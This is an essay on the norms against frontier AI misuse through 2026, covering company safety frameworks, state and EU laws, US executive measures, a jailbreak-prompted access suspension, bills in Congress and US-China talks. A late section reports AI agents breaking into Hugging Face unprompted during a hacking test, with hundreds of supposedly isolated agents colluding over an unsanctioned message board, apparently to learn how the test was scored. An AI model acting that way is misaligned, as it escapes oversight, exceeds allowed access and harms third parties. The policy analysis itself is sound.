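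Regulating in haste also causes problems. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe the federal response as a set of quick fixes that rest on laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare it to "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later change harder. They want Congress to rebuild the foundations of regulation and create an expert agency, which would take longer than news coverage of any incident lasts.

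The number of warnings to expect also depends on the kind of misuse. If a fraction q of successful attacks are catastrophic, and each attack is independent of the others, then

expected smaller attacks before the first catastrophe = (1 − q) / q

The fractions in these two examples are invented. If one successful hack in a hundred is catastrophic, an average of 99 smaller ones will come before the first catastrophe, and the chance of no warning is 1%. If half of successful attacks with engineered viruses are catastrophic, an average of one smaller attack will come first, and the chance of no warning is 50%. Waiting for warnings is therefore a reasonable plan for fraud, a risky one for hacking and a bad one for epidemics.

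The warnings of 2026 were also unusually informative because companies chose to disclose them. The Foundation for American Innovation essay points out that criminals and spies won't explain their methods afterwards. It also notes that the emergency team created after the Morris worm began with four part-time workers. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no such teams, and the international network took until about 2005 to build. The essay concludes that AI will allow far less time, and that the people who will respond to a malicious attack need to organise before it happens.

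## The norms set so far and what prompted them

Companies wrote the first norms against serious misuse of frontier models, starting in 2023. The European Union and several American states then put parts of those norms into law, and since May 2026 the US government has added testing agreements, orders and a voluntary pact. Most of these norms came from forecasts or test results, and few followed a serious case of misuse. Several of the newest followed break-ins by AI agents that nobody had told to attack.

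### How each kind of norm works

A company framework is an if-then commitment that a developer writes for itself, choosing which dangerous abilities to test for and where to set the capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. Anthropic's main threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to get and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

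The wording of a threshold also sets the baseline for measuring marginal risk. OpenAI used a fixed baseline, comparing a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. Meta considered whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, a developer could deny that its model met the threshold because a rival had already released something comparable.

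Disclosure laws require developers to publish their frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. They don't set a required level of safety, but the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

When a government tests a model before release, officials measure what it can do while only the developer has it. Even if they can't stop the release, they can warn the company and prepare defenders. Licensing lets them stop it, because the developer needs official approval to release the model.

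Identity checks let a developer give the public a version with strong safeguards and reserve a less restricted one for customers it has vetted. Anthropic released two versions of the same model in this way on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters against hacking and sensitive biology. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. This approach depends on the quality of the vetting, and Alibaba's thousands of fraudulent accounts show how easily a determined customer can get past weak checks.

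### Company promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. No law backed the promise. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, so eight of the twenty companies had not published one. One of the eight was Zhipu, which released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 six months later.

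All twelve published frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight specify when the company would halt development.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, and said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that had to meet its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to a model's files.

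In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that pausing while rivals carried on would not make anyone safer. Two months later it withheld Claude Mythos Preview anyway. Some revision is sensible, since companies learn which requirements matter, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes difficult to keep.

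The stronger biological safeguards of 2025 are the best evidence that frameworks can work. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies added filters for dangerous biology requests and protected the models' files more closely. Both had set their thresholds beforehand, and when the tests were unclear they acted as if the models had crossed them.

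It is harder to say how much misuse this prevented. Safeguards did little to hinder the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, but Anthropic's filters later limited the help that the bird flu researcher got.

### State and European laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024. The bill would have required safeguards and outside audits before release, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine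 is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 covers misuse unevenly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, whoever asks for it, but includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An operation like the Chinese espionage campaign, in which people approved each escalation, might therefore fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it did.

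The first public dispute over compliance came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under a disclosure law, companies write the frameworks they are held to, so vague wording protects them.

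Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier AI bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that a draft federal law published that month could override all three states' measures.

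The European Union's AI Act sets stronger norms. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published the month before. Under the code, companies define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to decide in advance what the next dangerous step would be. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

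Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order safeguards and take a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the limit is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

### Washington's measures in 2026

A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

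On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

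Thirty days is long enough to test a model's hacking ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network took less than a day. It's too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks. The order's threshold doesn't cover biology in any case.

#### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to do something close to licensing. In a letter, it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

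The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so foreigners could still get this ability despite the order.

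Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the finding, but testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

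Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a clear and fair process. It argues that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so the standard applied in June would stop nearly all new releases. What was missing was an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on

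- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

The Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these, if Anthropic's tests are right.

#### The unpublished testing framework

In August the White House completed the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting where officials presented it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. Most public information about the framework comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. While the government reviews a model, the company would limit its own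 employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. The framework leaves out open-weight models, as does Microsoft's later proposal.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Secrecy also limits the framework's value as a norm, because developers that haven't seen the threshold can't plan for it and outsiders can't tell whether a company has complied.

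#### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to stop their tools from hacking other systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Gold and Talcott immediately raised the question of enforcement (*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, 2026).

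The accord had no deadlines until early December, when a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the terms for the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a review by an independent committee of its board.

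A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, since the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also write the internal standards themselves. The dates will at least make it easy to see which companies have done nothing.

### The bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

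| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Government safety standards, enforced before release or internal use |
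| Status | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and would even let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Hashim and colleagues see delay as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act's other provisions would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would take effect around the end of 2028.

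Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. In September, a separate group of senators was negotiating a bill that would also let the government block releases but would override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Before or after the harm

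The last column of the table concerns the harm that each norm was meant to prevent.

| Norm | Date | Force | What prompted it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary | Forecasts | Before |
| Stronger biological safeguards | May–July 2025 | Company policy | Tests could not rule out help to novices | Before |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Forecasts | Before |
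| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Law | Forecasts | Before |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Law | Forecasts | Before |
| Executive order and testing framework | June and August 2026 | Voluntary | Apparently Mythos Preview's hacking ability | After a warning, before known harm from such models |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12–30 June 2026 | Binding order | A reported jailbreak | After a near miss, at most |
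| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Break-ins by AI agents | After harm, but not from misuse |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | 2026 | Not passed | Agent break-ins and expert warnings | After harm from agents, before catastrophic misuse |

Norms have most clearly come before the harm for biological weapons. For hacking, this is true only of catastrophic attacks, because the Chinese campaign took place in the same month that Newsom signed SB 53. Norms against everyday misuse, such as the laws on sexual deepfakes, have mostly come after the harm.

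Most of the early norms are mild. They require companies to test and disclose, or depend on their goodwill. The EU is the main exception, because the Commission's power to remove a model was already law before any catastrophe occurred. The one time the US government forced a frontier model offline, it acted within three days of the release, on evidence of a minor flaw and with a tool designed to control exports.

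### Misuse and incidents without a malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

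Most safeguards against misuse could not have stopped this. OpenAI itself was running the agents, so there was no customer to identify and no account to close. Better isolation of the test and closer monitoring of the agents would have helped.

Two U.S. representatives responded within days by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut them off, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would also let the government order a shutdown. Such a switch would not work against misuse of open-weight models. It would work against a criminal who uses a hosted model, but closing the account would also stop them, with less disruption.

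The timing of the 2026 measures largely explains what they cover. The May testing agreements, the June order and the directive followed Mythos Preview and the jailbreak, and are about what someone could do with a capable model. The measures since July are mostly about what a model might do by itself. The accord's auditors, for instance, are to check whether systems work as intended, and a model that writes convincing emails for a fraudster could pass this check. When the task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents of rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

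The bills have a similar bias. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as a reason to legislate. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models, which would not obviously include a customer's deliberate attack. Rep. Trahan (2026), a summary of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, lists as critical incidents theft of a model's files, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A large fraud or espionage campaign would count only if it were catastrophic.

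Another House bill addresses AI systems that improve themselves. Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support ways to slow automated AI development.

Some measures address both misuse by users and danger from the model itself. The power to block a release applies to either, and a developer that protects its files well makes both theft and escape harder. Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal explicitly covers both dangers. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggests that government experts could test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Her standards would also cover open-source models, but the proposal has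 no legislative text and leaves enforcement for later.

### The talks between the United States and China

The talks between the United States and China matter for misuse, despite their small results, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

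Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Two years earlier, the White House had published President Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

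None of the commitments made public in 2026 deals with criminals, terrorists or open-weight releases. The incident channel could still help, for example if one government learned that a criminal group had stolen a model. Governments are unlikely to use it to warn each other about espionage, because each would have to report on its own spies.
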